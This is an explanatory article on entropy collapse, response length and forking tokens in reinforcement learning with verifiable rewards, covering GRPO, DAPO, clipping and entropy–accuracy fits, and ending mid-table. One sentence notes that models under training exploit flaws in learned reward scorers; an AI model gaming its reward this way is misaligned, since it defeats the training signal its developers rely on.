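# Entropy collapse, response length and high-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

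## What is measured during a reasoning RL run?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with test cases. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program marks each one right or wrong. The model's weights are then updated to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. RLVR is a key technique behind "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

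During a reasoning RL run, people track how certain the model is about its next word, how long its answers are, and how many of them are correct. Several groups published curves of these measurements in 2025, and the same patterns recurred. Most of this evidence comes from open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics, with one exception, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

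### One training step

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then randomly samples the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*, and one complete sampled response is called a *rollout*. The *base model* is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

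*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight rollouts per question. If two of the eight reach the correct answer, the checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

The next step is to turn rewards into *advantages*, which say how much better or worse a response did than its group. The usual algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's own average:

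$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one response had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a correct response is reinforced more strongly when correct responses are rare. If all eight or none had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the update.

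Every token in a response gets the same advantage. A wrong response may contain forty correct steps and one arithmetic error, and the update pushes down the probability of the tokens in all of them.

The update itself adjusts the weights to increase the following objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

where response $i$ contributes

$$S_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

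The symbols are as follows.

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions $q$ and over the groups of responses sampled for them.
- $G$ is the group size, eight in the example, and $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the responses.
- $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of response $i$ under $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since sampling.
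- $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping limits, often at 0.2.
- $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty on drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier copy of the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the drift.

Much of the later argument about entropy depends on clipping, which removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction the objective rewards. Suppose a token in one of the two correct responses had probability 0.10 at sampling. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the objective rewards an increase up to 0.12. Above that, the min selects the clipped value, which is constant, so the token's gradient is zero. For a token in a wrong response with the same starting probability, the downward push stops at 0.08. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the limit applies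 in only one direction for each sign of the advantage, so if a token from a correct response has dropped below 0.08, the objective still pulls it back up. A token's probability can also move past its bound because all tokens share the same weights, and updates driven by other tokens can change it.

Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient update of a round, because the current policy and the sampling policy are still identical and every ratio is exactly 1. DeepSeek's main training run and the DAPO run described below both spread each batch of rollouts over 16 successive updates. The ratios drift from 1 only during the later updates, and some then reach the clipping limits.

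Runs that use GRPO can differ a good deal in their settings, including how tightly they are clipped. DeepSeekMath used a learned model to score responses and set $\beta$ to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) switched to fixed rules for reasoning problems, partly because a model under training tends to find and exploit flaws in a learned scorer, and lowered $\beta$ to 0.001. For the first reinforcement stage of the finished R1 model, it set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping applies.

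### What DAPO changes

Many experiments on entropy use a GRPO variant called Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, which a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published as *DAPO* on 17 March 2025. It differs from GRPO in five ways.

It removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, on the grounds that training for long reasoning moves the model far from its starting point anyway.

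DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change called *clip-higher*. It does this because the standard upper limit, which caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, restricts increases for unlikely tokens but not likely ones. With a limit of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in a round, while a token at 0.9 has a bound of 1.08, above the maximum possible probability. With a limit of 0.28, the unlikely token can rise to 0.0128, an increase that is still small but 40% larger than before.

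The third change concerns averaging. GRPO averages over the tokens within each response and then over the responses, so every response has the same weight regardless of its length. DAPO averages once over all tokens in the group. Suppose seven of the eight responses have 500 tokens each and the last has 2,000. GRPO gives each token in a short response a weight of 1/4,000 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/16,000, while DAPO gives every token a weight of 1/5,500.

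DAPO also discards questions for which the group's responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results (*dynamic sampling*). The question with two correct responses out of eight would stay in. Last, it adds a graded penalty for very long responses. In the main run, the penalty started at 16,384 tokens and grew steadily to −1 at 20,480, where generation stopped. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds its own method on essentially the same changes.

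### Entropy at one position, on average, and over a whole response

Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. *Token entropy* applies it to the model's next-token distribution at one position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_{t,j}$ the probability of the $j$-th token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

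If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0101 + 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.056 nats. An even choice between two tokens gives 0.69 nats, and an even choice among four gives log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The maximum for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is about 11.9 nats, though reasoning text seldom comes near it. The exponential of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, which is 4 for the even choice among four tokens and about 1.06 for the near-certain case.

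Two details matter when comparing papers. First, entropy describes the whole distribution at a position, so the same word can appear where entropy is high in one sentence and where it is low in another, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Second, entropy depends on the sampling temperature, a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and raises the entropy without changing the weights.

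*Policy entropy* is token entropy averaged over the positions of sampled responses, and training software usually logs it. Cui and colleagues average within each response first and then across responses, as do *No Free Lunch* (2025) and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). Hao and colleagues instead pool all the tokens and take one average. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 and another has 900 tokens with a mean of 0.1. The first method gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.14. Both methods usually show entropy moving in the same direction during training, but absolute values from different papers may not be comparable.

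It is easy to read policy entropy as a measure of how varied the model's answers are. It isn't quite that. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities, so the entropy of the distribution over complete responses is the expected *sum* of the token entropies over a response's $L$ positions:

$$H(\text{response}\mid q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}H_t\right]$$

If a model's responses go from 500 tokens at 0.3 nats per token to 2,000 tokens at 0.1 during training, policy entropy, which is averaged per token, falls by two thirds, but the entropy of whole responses rises from 150 nats to 200. When length and policy entropy both change, as they often do in these runs, the logged entropy curve alone doesn't show whether the range of possible responses has narrowed. Whole-response entropy includes differences in wording as well as in method, so it can be high even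 when the responses all express the same idea in different words.

### Length and pass@k

*Response length* is the average number of tokens per rollout in a training batch, including rollouts with wrong answers. Every run has a maximum length, and generation stops there even if the model hasn't finished, so the average can't exceed it.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 0.25, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 90%. In practice $p$ is unknown, so pass@k is estimated from a finite set of samples. If two of eight samples are correct, 15 of the 70 ways to choose four samples contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

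Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and papers average it over many samples per problem to reduce noise. DeepSeek used 64 samples and DAPO used 32 for their results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest whose problems most of these papers use as a test. Pass@$k$ with a larger $k$ measures whether the model can produce a correct solution at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@8 on base models for this purpose, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if a model never samples a correct answer.

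In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over $K$ samples on two mathematics benchmarks but left pass@K unchanged. It attributed this to training making correct answers more frequent among those the model could already produce. The model had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised training on worked solutions, so the result may not hold for runs that start from a base model.

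### Three observations from 2025

Longer responses were the first pattern to draw wide notice. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model using only reinforcement learning. Average response length rose steadily over 10,400 training steps, while accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the rise reflects a change in the cap on response length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The DeepSeekMath run a year earlier had capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which left little room for such growth. By March 2025, Liu and colleagues cited three other groups that had reproduced the lengthening with various algorithms, though they suspected that GRPO's way of averaging accounted for some of it. Length doesn't always grow steadily, and in the *DAPO* runs it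 stalled or shrank for considerable stretches.

The DAPO team also drew attention to the fall in entropy. In its first runs with plain PPO and GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, policy entropy dropped quickly and the responses in some groups came out nearly identical, a pattern known as *entropy collapse*. Two months later, Cui and colleagues reported a fall in entropy in all 11 base models they trained on mathematics and code without any intervention to keep entropy up. The models came from four families and ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In every case entropy fell steeply at the start and continued falling to near zero, with an average of 73% of the fall occurring in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They traced the fall to the reinforcement of tokens that were already likely. In the DAPO run with clip-higher, which is an intervention of this kind, entropy rose slowly.

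The third observation, from June 2025, is about where in a response the change happens. Wang and colleagues first had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, answer AIME problems and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the model was almost certain of the next token. Only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. These uncertain positions typically held words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the certain ones held word endings and fragments of formulas. They call the uncertain tokens *forking tokens*, because the reasoning could continue from there in several ways. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar split.

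They then trained a 14-billion-parameter base model with DAPO and tracked entropy at the same positions throughout training. Entropy changed mostly where it had started high and hardly moved elsewhere. The set of high-entropy positions also stayed quite stable. At the end of training, 86.7% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy had also been in the base model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In further experiments, they restricted training to the forking tokens to test whether these positions also account for the gains in accuracy.

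Entropy at a position can stay the same even when training changes the model's predictions there. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and training swaps the two, the entropy is unchanged, but the model now usually writes the other token. The *divergence* between the trained model's next-token distribution and the base model's at the same position measures such changes.

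Every quantity defined here comes from the model's outputs: the probabilities at its last layer, the text it samples, and the scores a program assigns to that text. Two networks that computed the same probabilities in different ways would therefore produce identical curves. DAPO reports that its model began to check and revise its own steps during training, but leaves the explanation to future research. Wang and colleagues write that the mechanisms of RLVR are "not yet well understood". The weights must change for entropy to fall, for responses to lengthen, and for the effects of training to concentrate at a few token positions, but it is unclear how they change, or whether a single change accounts for all three.

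## Why does entropy fall during training?

In the 11 base models that Cui and colleagues trained, accuracy rose at about the same pace as entropy fell. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, those figures had reached 94% and 93%. The match was close enough that the team fitted a formula predicting accuracy from entropy.

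They also derived when a single training step lowers or raises entropy. The result covers one token position at a time. Later papers build on this derivation but dispute how well it works as an estimate for individual tokens.

### How moving one logit changes the entropy

The last layer of a language model produces a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

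$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training moves the logits. If the logit of token $i$ rises a little, token $i$ gains probability and every other token loses some in proportion to what it had:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=p_j\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The entropy is $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, and its derivative is

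$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=-\sum_j \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}\,(\log p_j+1)$$

The 1 in the bracket drops out, because the changes in probability sum to zero. Substituting the previous line leaves

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=-p_i\,(\log p_i+H)$$

The sign of the change in entropy depends on the bracket. When $p_i$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, the bracket is positive, so raising the token's logit lowers the entropy and makes the distribution more certain. Raising the logit of a token below this threshold increases the entropy. The threshold is one over $e^{H}$, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy.

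In a real update all the logits move at once, by amounts $\Delta z_i$, and the effects add up:

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i+H)\,\Delta z_i=-\,\text{Cov}(\log p,\ \Delta z)$$

The last step holds because $H$ is minus the average log-probability, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. The covariance is positive when the rising logits tend to belong to tokens that were already likely. This result is the central lemma in Cui and colleagues' paper, which adapts the proof from an online article by Jiacai Liu.

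Suppose the model's next token is "thus" (probability 0.7), "but" (0.2) or "suppose" (0.1). The entropy is 0.802 nats, so a small increase in a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-0.802}$, or about 0.45, and raises it if the probability is below that. Raising the logit of "thus" by 0.1 changes the entropy by about −0.7 × (−0.357 + 0.802) × 0.1, a fall of about 0.031. Raising the logit of "suppose" by the same amount changes it by about −0.1 × (−2.303 + 0.802) × 0.1, a rise of about 0.015.

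### What the derivation assumes

The lemma is accurate only for small steps. When the logit of "thus" rises by 0.1, it predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0312 nats, and recomputing all three probabilities gives a fall of 0.0315. For large steps, it can get the direction wrong. If the logit of "suppose" rises by 4, the lemma predicts that entropy will rise by 0.60 nats, but the probability of "suppose" reaches 0.86 and entropy falls by 0.32. Rewarding an unlikely token therefore raises entropy at first, but if the reward continues until that token dominates, entropy ends up lower than it started.

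The derivation also treats each logit as a free parameter, as if the model stored separate scores for each context. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update that raises the probability of "thus" in one sentence also shifts probabilities in others.

Extending the result from one position to the logged entropy curve requires a further approximation, because the lemma averages over the positions that the old policy visits, while the updated policy generates different text. Policy entropy could fall because the new responses contain more near-certain positions, even if the entropy at each position stayed the same.

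### Bringing in the reward

Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model samples a token $a$ and the response earns an advantage $A$. With a learning rate $\eta$ and no clipping, one gradient step raises the logit of $a$ by $\eta A(1-p_a)$ and lowers the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta A p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives token $i$. If $A$ is negative, the logit of $a$ falls and the others rise.

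The model samples likely tokens more often and therefore reinforces them more often, but this alone doesn't explain why entropy falls. If every token earned the same advantage, the expected change in entropy would be zero to first order. In the example, with $\eta A$ at 0.1, reinforcing "thus" lowers the entropy by 0.014, while reinforcing "but" raises it by 0.033 and "suppose" by 0.032. The model samples "thus" 70% of the time, but the rarer tokens have larger effects, so the changes cancel on average: 0.7 × 0.014 equals 0.2 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.032.

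So the likely tokens also have to do better than the unlikely ones. Let $A(a)$ be the average advantage of the responses that continue with token $a$. Averaged over samples, the logit of $a$ then changes by $\eta\,p_a A(a)$, and the lemma becomes

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log p,\ p\cdot A\big)$$

Say that responses continuing with "thus" are correct 50% of the time, those with "but" 30% and those with "suppose" 20%. The overall success rate is 43%, so the advantages before normalization are +0.07, −0.13 and −0.23. With $\eta$ set to 1 to keep the numbers readable, the entropy falls by 0.023. If the success rates are instead 40%, 40% and 70%, the overall rate is still 43%, but the least likely continuation now has the highest success rate, and the entropy rises by about 0.010.

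Training usually resembles the case where "thus" does best, because base models already tend to give correct continuations higher probability. Cui and colleagues infer this from the strongly positive covariance they measured early in training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, gave to its own correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the correct responses generally had higher probability per token. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was smaller.

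The formula also helps explain why entropy falls quickly at first and then slowly. If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, raising the likelier token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by less than 0.005, about a seventh of the effect when the likelier token has probability 0.7. The logit itself also moves less, because the model almost never samples the alternative and so has little difference in reward to learn from. As the model becomes more certain at each position, each update removes less entropy, and the fall slows down without any change in the algorithm.

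### How well the covariance matches real runs

To test the formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making only one update per batch so that clipping had no effect. They treated each whole response as a single action, computed the covariance within each question's group of responses, and averaged it over the batch. The covariance and the drop in entropy at each step followed similar curves, starting high and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout.

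This evidence is supportive but fairly indirect. Many quantities start large and shrink during training, so two such curves can match without one causing the other. The test also concerns whole responses, with log-probabilities divided by length, while the lemma is about the choice of a single token.

A comparison between questions gives slightly stronger evidence. The team sorted questions into three groups by how often the model answered them correctly. Easy questions had a higher covariance than hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, since the continuations that the model favors on a hard question do not reliably lead to a correct answer. Easy questions should therefore contribute more to the loss of entropy.

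The covariance is also very unevenly spread over tokens. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the per-token values had a mean of 0.003, but the top 2% of tokens averaged 1.385 and the top 0.02% averaged 5.654. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. These values are for a simpler form of the covariance, between log-probability and advantage, which applies to a related algorithm, natural policy gradient. The pressures to lower and to raise entropy therefore nearly cancelled at that step.

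Hao and colleagues object to these per-token values. The lemma compares a token with the alternatives at the same position, but the per-token calculation compares it with the average of all tokens in the batch, as though every position had the same entropy. They measured the actual change in entropy at individual positions in three Qwen models. Its rank correlation with the covariance was only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for the estimate from their own formula.

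That is a large improvement, and it suggests that the covariance is a poor guide to what happens at a particular position. It doesn't refute the lemma, which never makes the comparison across the batch. The newer formula isn't precise either. Its linear correlation with the true change was about 0.4, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained, although the paper calls it precise because its average squared error was very small. The formula also relies on the free-logit assumption.

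### Four kinds of token

The formula from Hao and colleagues for the entropy change at one position is

$$\Delta H\approx-\frac{\eta}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{I}_{\text{clip}}\,A}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\;\pi_\theta(1-\pi_\theta)\,(\log\pi_\theta+H)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are again the current and the sampling policy, and $L$ is now the number of tokens in the whole group of responses. The indicator $\mathbb{I}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 if clipping has removed the token's gradient and 1 otherwise. The paper identifies four governing factors: clipping, the advantage, the token's probability, and the entropy already present at the position.

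The bracket $\log\pi_\theta+H$ is the one from the original lemma, so the two accounts agree on which tokens push entropy up and which push it down. They differ in how much weight each token gets. The direction depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the token lies above or below the dividing line:

| | In a correct response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
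| Unlikely token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Penalizing an unlikely token lowers entropy because most of the probability it loses goes to tokens that were already likely, whereas penalizing a likely token spreads its probability among the alternatives.

The team then intervened on each of the table's four cells separately. They picked 10% of the cell's tokens and doubled the weight of their updates if the cell raises entropy, or removed those updates if it lowers entropy. All four interventions left entropy higher than in an ordinary GRPO run. This is stronger evidence than matching curves because it shows that changing the updates changes entropy in the predicted direction. It also shows that wrong responses contribute to the fall through their unlikely tokens.

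### Are correct answers the main source?

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages, which are the tokens in correct responses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 17,000 mathematics problems in many different ways and recorded the entropy at the end of each run. The model's entropy before training was about 0.366 nats.

| Run | Final entropy (nats) |
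|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 0.015 |
| Lower clipping limit loosened from 0.2 to 0.28 | 0.016 |
| Standard GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| Standard GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 |
| Lower clipping limit tightened from 0.2 to 0.12 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |
| Standard GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 |
| Upper clipping limit raised from 0.2 to 0.28 | 0.539 |
| Wrong responses only | 0.884 |

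Training on correct responses alone produced the lowest entropy of these runs, slightly below standard GRPO. Training on wrong responses alone more than doubled entropy from its starting value. Hao and colleagues found the same contrast. So updates from correct responses are enough to cause entropy collapse, which doesn't happen without them.

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that the model samples likely tokens most often, so positive advantages mostly strengthen tokens that are already likely, while negative advantages mostly weaken those same tokens. As the example with "thus" showed, frequency alone has no net effect on entropy to first order, because each rarer sample changes entropy more. The free-logit picture makes a second prediction that doesn't fit these runs. Rewarding correct responses and punishing wrong ones amount to the same goal, so without clipping both should move the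 logits in the same average direction. Both kinds of training should then lower entropy, perhaps at different speeds.

In practice, training on only correct responses and training on only wrong ones moved entropy in opposite directions, so something outside the simple formula must affect it. Clipping may be one cause. In correct responses, it mostly blocks probability increases for unlikely tokens, which would have raised entropy. In wrong responses, it mostly blocks probability decreases for unlikely tokens, which would have lowered entropy. Shared weights could also matter. If an update also affects similar contexts, a rewarded token may keep gaining probability until it dominates, while a punished one loses probability to others. One-sided runs with a single update per batch would help separate the two explanations, since clipping has no effect there.

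"Positive advantages cause the collapse" fairly summarizes the experiment but oversimplifies the mechanism. Unlikely tokens in correct responses also have positive advantages, and reinforcing them raises entropy.

### The balance between rising and falling

*Entropy flow* is a way of adding up these opposing contributions. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, published in May 2026, estimates the entropy change for every token in a batch, using a formula based on the one from Hao and colleagues. It then compares the total for tokens that raise entropy with the total for those that lower it, at each step of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During the first 50 steps, the entropy-lowering total was much larger, and policy entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to close to zero. The net flow then shrank towards zero as well.

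This explanation is partly circular, since entropy can only fall if the decreases outweigh the increases. It is still useful because totals estimated from individual tokens follow the timing of the measured fall. Once the model is almost certain at nearly every position, neither kind of token can change the entropy much. That is probably why entropy stays steady after the fall, rather than because the increases and decreases have reached a healthy balance.

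Cui and colleagues' covariance and the four-way table both describe the same imbalance. When the average covariance is positive, the table's entropy-lowering cells together have a larger effect than its entropy-raising cells. Several groups have designed remedies that act on one or more of these cells.

### What sets the speed of the fall

Clipping strongly affects entropy, and its upper and lower limits have opposite effects. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first 10 steps of a GRPO run and found that they fell mostly on unlikely tokens, whose probability ratios change most easily. A tight upper limit therefore suppresses rare tokens in correct responses, which would have raised entropy. A tight lower limit protects rare tokens in wrong responses, which slows the fall in entropy. The token-level estimates in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy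 Entropy Flow Optimization* are consistent with this. Tokens clipped at the upper limit tended to have a positive entropy change, and those clipped at the lower limit a negative one.

The final entropies reported by Jin and colleagues fit this account. When the upper limit was raised to 0.28, entropy ended above its starting value. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount made the collapse slightly worse, while tightening it made the collapse milder. Removing clipping left more entropy than the standard limits did, so symmetric clipping at 0.2 seems on balance to speed up the fall.

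However, clipping isn't the root cause, because entropy also falls in runs with one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect. It fell by about two thirds in such a run from Jin and colleagues and nearly to zero in the one from May 2026.

These two results conflict on how much the number of updates per batch matters. Jin and colleagues found that one update per batch left more than six times as much entropy as four. The 2026 team compared one update with eight and got almost the same entropy curve. The learning rate may be one reason. Jin and colleagues kept it fixed, so a run with four updates per batch took four times as many gradient steps on the same amount of sampled text, and part of its faster collapse may reflect more training. The 2026 paper lists a learning rate nearly three times higher for its one-update runs, which would partly offset their smaller number of updates.

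More updates amplify whichever change in entropy the other settings produce, so they don't always lower it. With the upper limit at 0.28, where entropy rises, Jin and colleagues found that additional updates made it rise faster.

The variety of the training questions also matters, though the evidence is weaker. The same team grouped the 17,000 problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity, then built small training sets of closely related problems from the largest clusters and random sets of the same size for comparison. Final entropy was 0.118 with all the problems and 0.086 to 0.090 with 1,246 of them, but only 0.024 to 0.029 with 616. Over a run of a given length, the model also sees each question in a smaller set more often, so repetition, rather than reduced variety, could account for some of this drop.

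Comparing sets of equal size avoids that problem, and the differences are then modest. At 616 problems, entropy ended at 0.024 for the clustered set and 0.029 for the random one. Entropy was lower for the clustered set at four of the five sizes, but higher at 5,031 problems.

The decline in entropy also depends on the starting model and the training data. Hao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all eventually lost their entropy, but from different starting levels and at different speeds. The entropy curve also differed across three mathematics datasets. Within a single run, entropy fell in much the same way on four sets of unseen mathematics problems, so the model was also becoming more certain on problems outside its training data.

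Nearly all of these tests of the mechanism use Qwen models with at most 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. Jin and colleagues report the same findings for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall in a wider range of models, but they note that other groups observed different entropy patterns when starting from other models or training on responses the model had not sampled itself.

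## Does the entropy curve predict how good the model becomes?

In the runs of Cui and colleagues, a formula with two fitted numbers links policy entropy to accuracy from the start of training to the end:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems and $H$ is policy entropy. (A summary box in the same paper misprints the formula with $b$ inside the exponential, which would make every accuracy negative.) The formula implies that accuracy has a ceiling, which a team could work out early in a run. The formula fits well when training lets entropy fall on its own, but no longer holds when the training method changes how entropy behaves.

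### What the formula implies

Accuracy rises linearly as $e^{H}$, the equivalent number of equally likely options, falls. Entropy can't go below zero, where $e^{H}$ is 1, so accuracy can't go above $b-a$. The coefficient $a$ is the accuracy gained for each unit that $e^{H}$ falls.

Suppose $a$ is 0.30 and $b$ is 0.75, numbers invented for illustration. A model that starts with 0.5 nats of entropy has an accuracy of $0.75 - 0.30 \times e^{0.5}$, or 25.5%. Its accuracy rises to 38.4% at 0.2 nats and 45% at zero. More training with the same method wouldn't raise it further, because entropy can't fall below zero.

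The formula doesn't include time, so to forecast accuracy at a later step, one has to know the entropy at that step or assume it will be close to zero by then.

A close fit is good evidence that entropy and accuracy change together smoothly, but weak evidence that the relationship is exponential. In the invented example, a straight line from the starting point to the end point stays within 1.2 percentage points of the exponential curve.

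### Fits and forecasts

Cui and colleagues report close fits for all the model families they trained, in both mathematics and code. Each curve has two coefficients, $a$ and $b$, and describes more than 200 measurements. On Qwen2.5-7B, two other algorithms that compute advantages differently produced the same curve as GRPO. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so they suggest forecasting a large model's final accuracy from smaller models. The coefficients also depend on the training data.

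To test whether the formula could forecast the rest of a run, they fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in code. At the final step, the errors were 0.5% in mathematics and 1.9% in code.

These errors are small, but the test was fairly easy. The forecast began after the first 36 steps, about 15% of the run, and most of the fall in entropy usually happens before then. If that was true here, both curves were already flattening, which made them easier to predict than if they had still been changing steeply.

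Cui and colleagues write that the predictability may not be universal, because entropy behaved differently in some other groups' runs.

### Similar accuracy at very different entropies

The fits above compare different moments within runs that had no intervention on entropy. A harder test is to compare runs with different final entropies. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 19 different ways. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to between 42.2% and 45.7%, while final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.884 nats. The two most accurate runs scored 45.7% and 45.5%, yet one ended with eleven times as much entropy as the other. The runs with the lowest and highest entropy were both among the three least accurate.

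These numbers allow a rough check of the formula. Fitting it to the base model (0.366 nats, 20.4%) and the finished GRPO run with four updates per batch (0.018 nats, 45.0%) gives $a$ ≈ 0.58 and $b$ ≈ 1.04. Another run, which used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, ended at 0.309 nats. The fitted formula predicts 25% at that entropy, but the model scored 45.4%. The run trained only on wrong responses ended at 0.884 nats, where the formula predicts an impossible −36%, but the model scored 42.7%.

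A curve through two points is crude, but these errors are too large to come from a slightly wrong coefficient. They don't contradict the original result, because Cui and colleagues restrict the formula to training without entropy control. But they show that the formula doesn't mean a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy.

The relationship also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues found rank correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.15 to +0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following test, although all the training data were mathematical.

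*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) similarly compares six training objectives on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Besides GRPO and DAPO, it tests four variants that control entropy or use it. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov (both from Cui and colleagues) limit updates on the tokens that lower entropy most. EP-GRPO uses entropy to adjust the advantages, and GTPO limits the growth of entropy from wrong responses. Within each model size, only the objective varied.

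The scores below are accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They were measured with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token.

| Objective | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Pass@64, 3B | Pass@64, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 36.0 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 77.2 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 72.8 | 93.2 | not reported |
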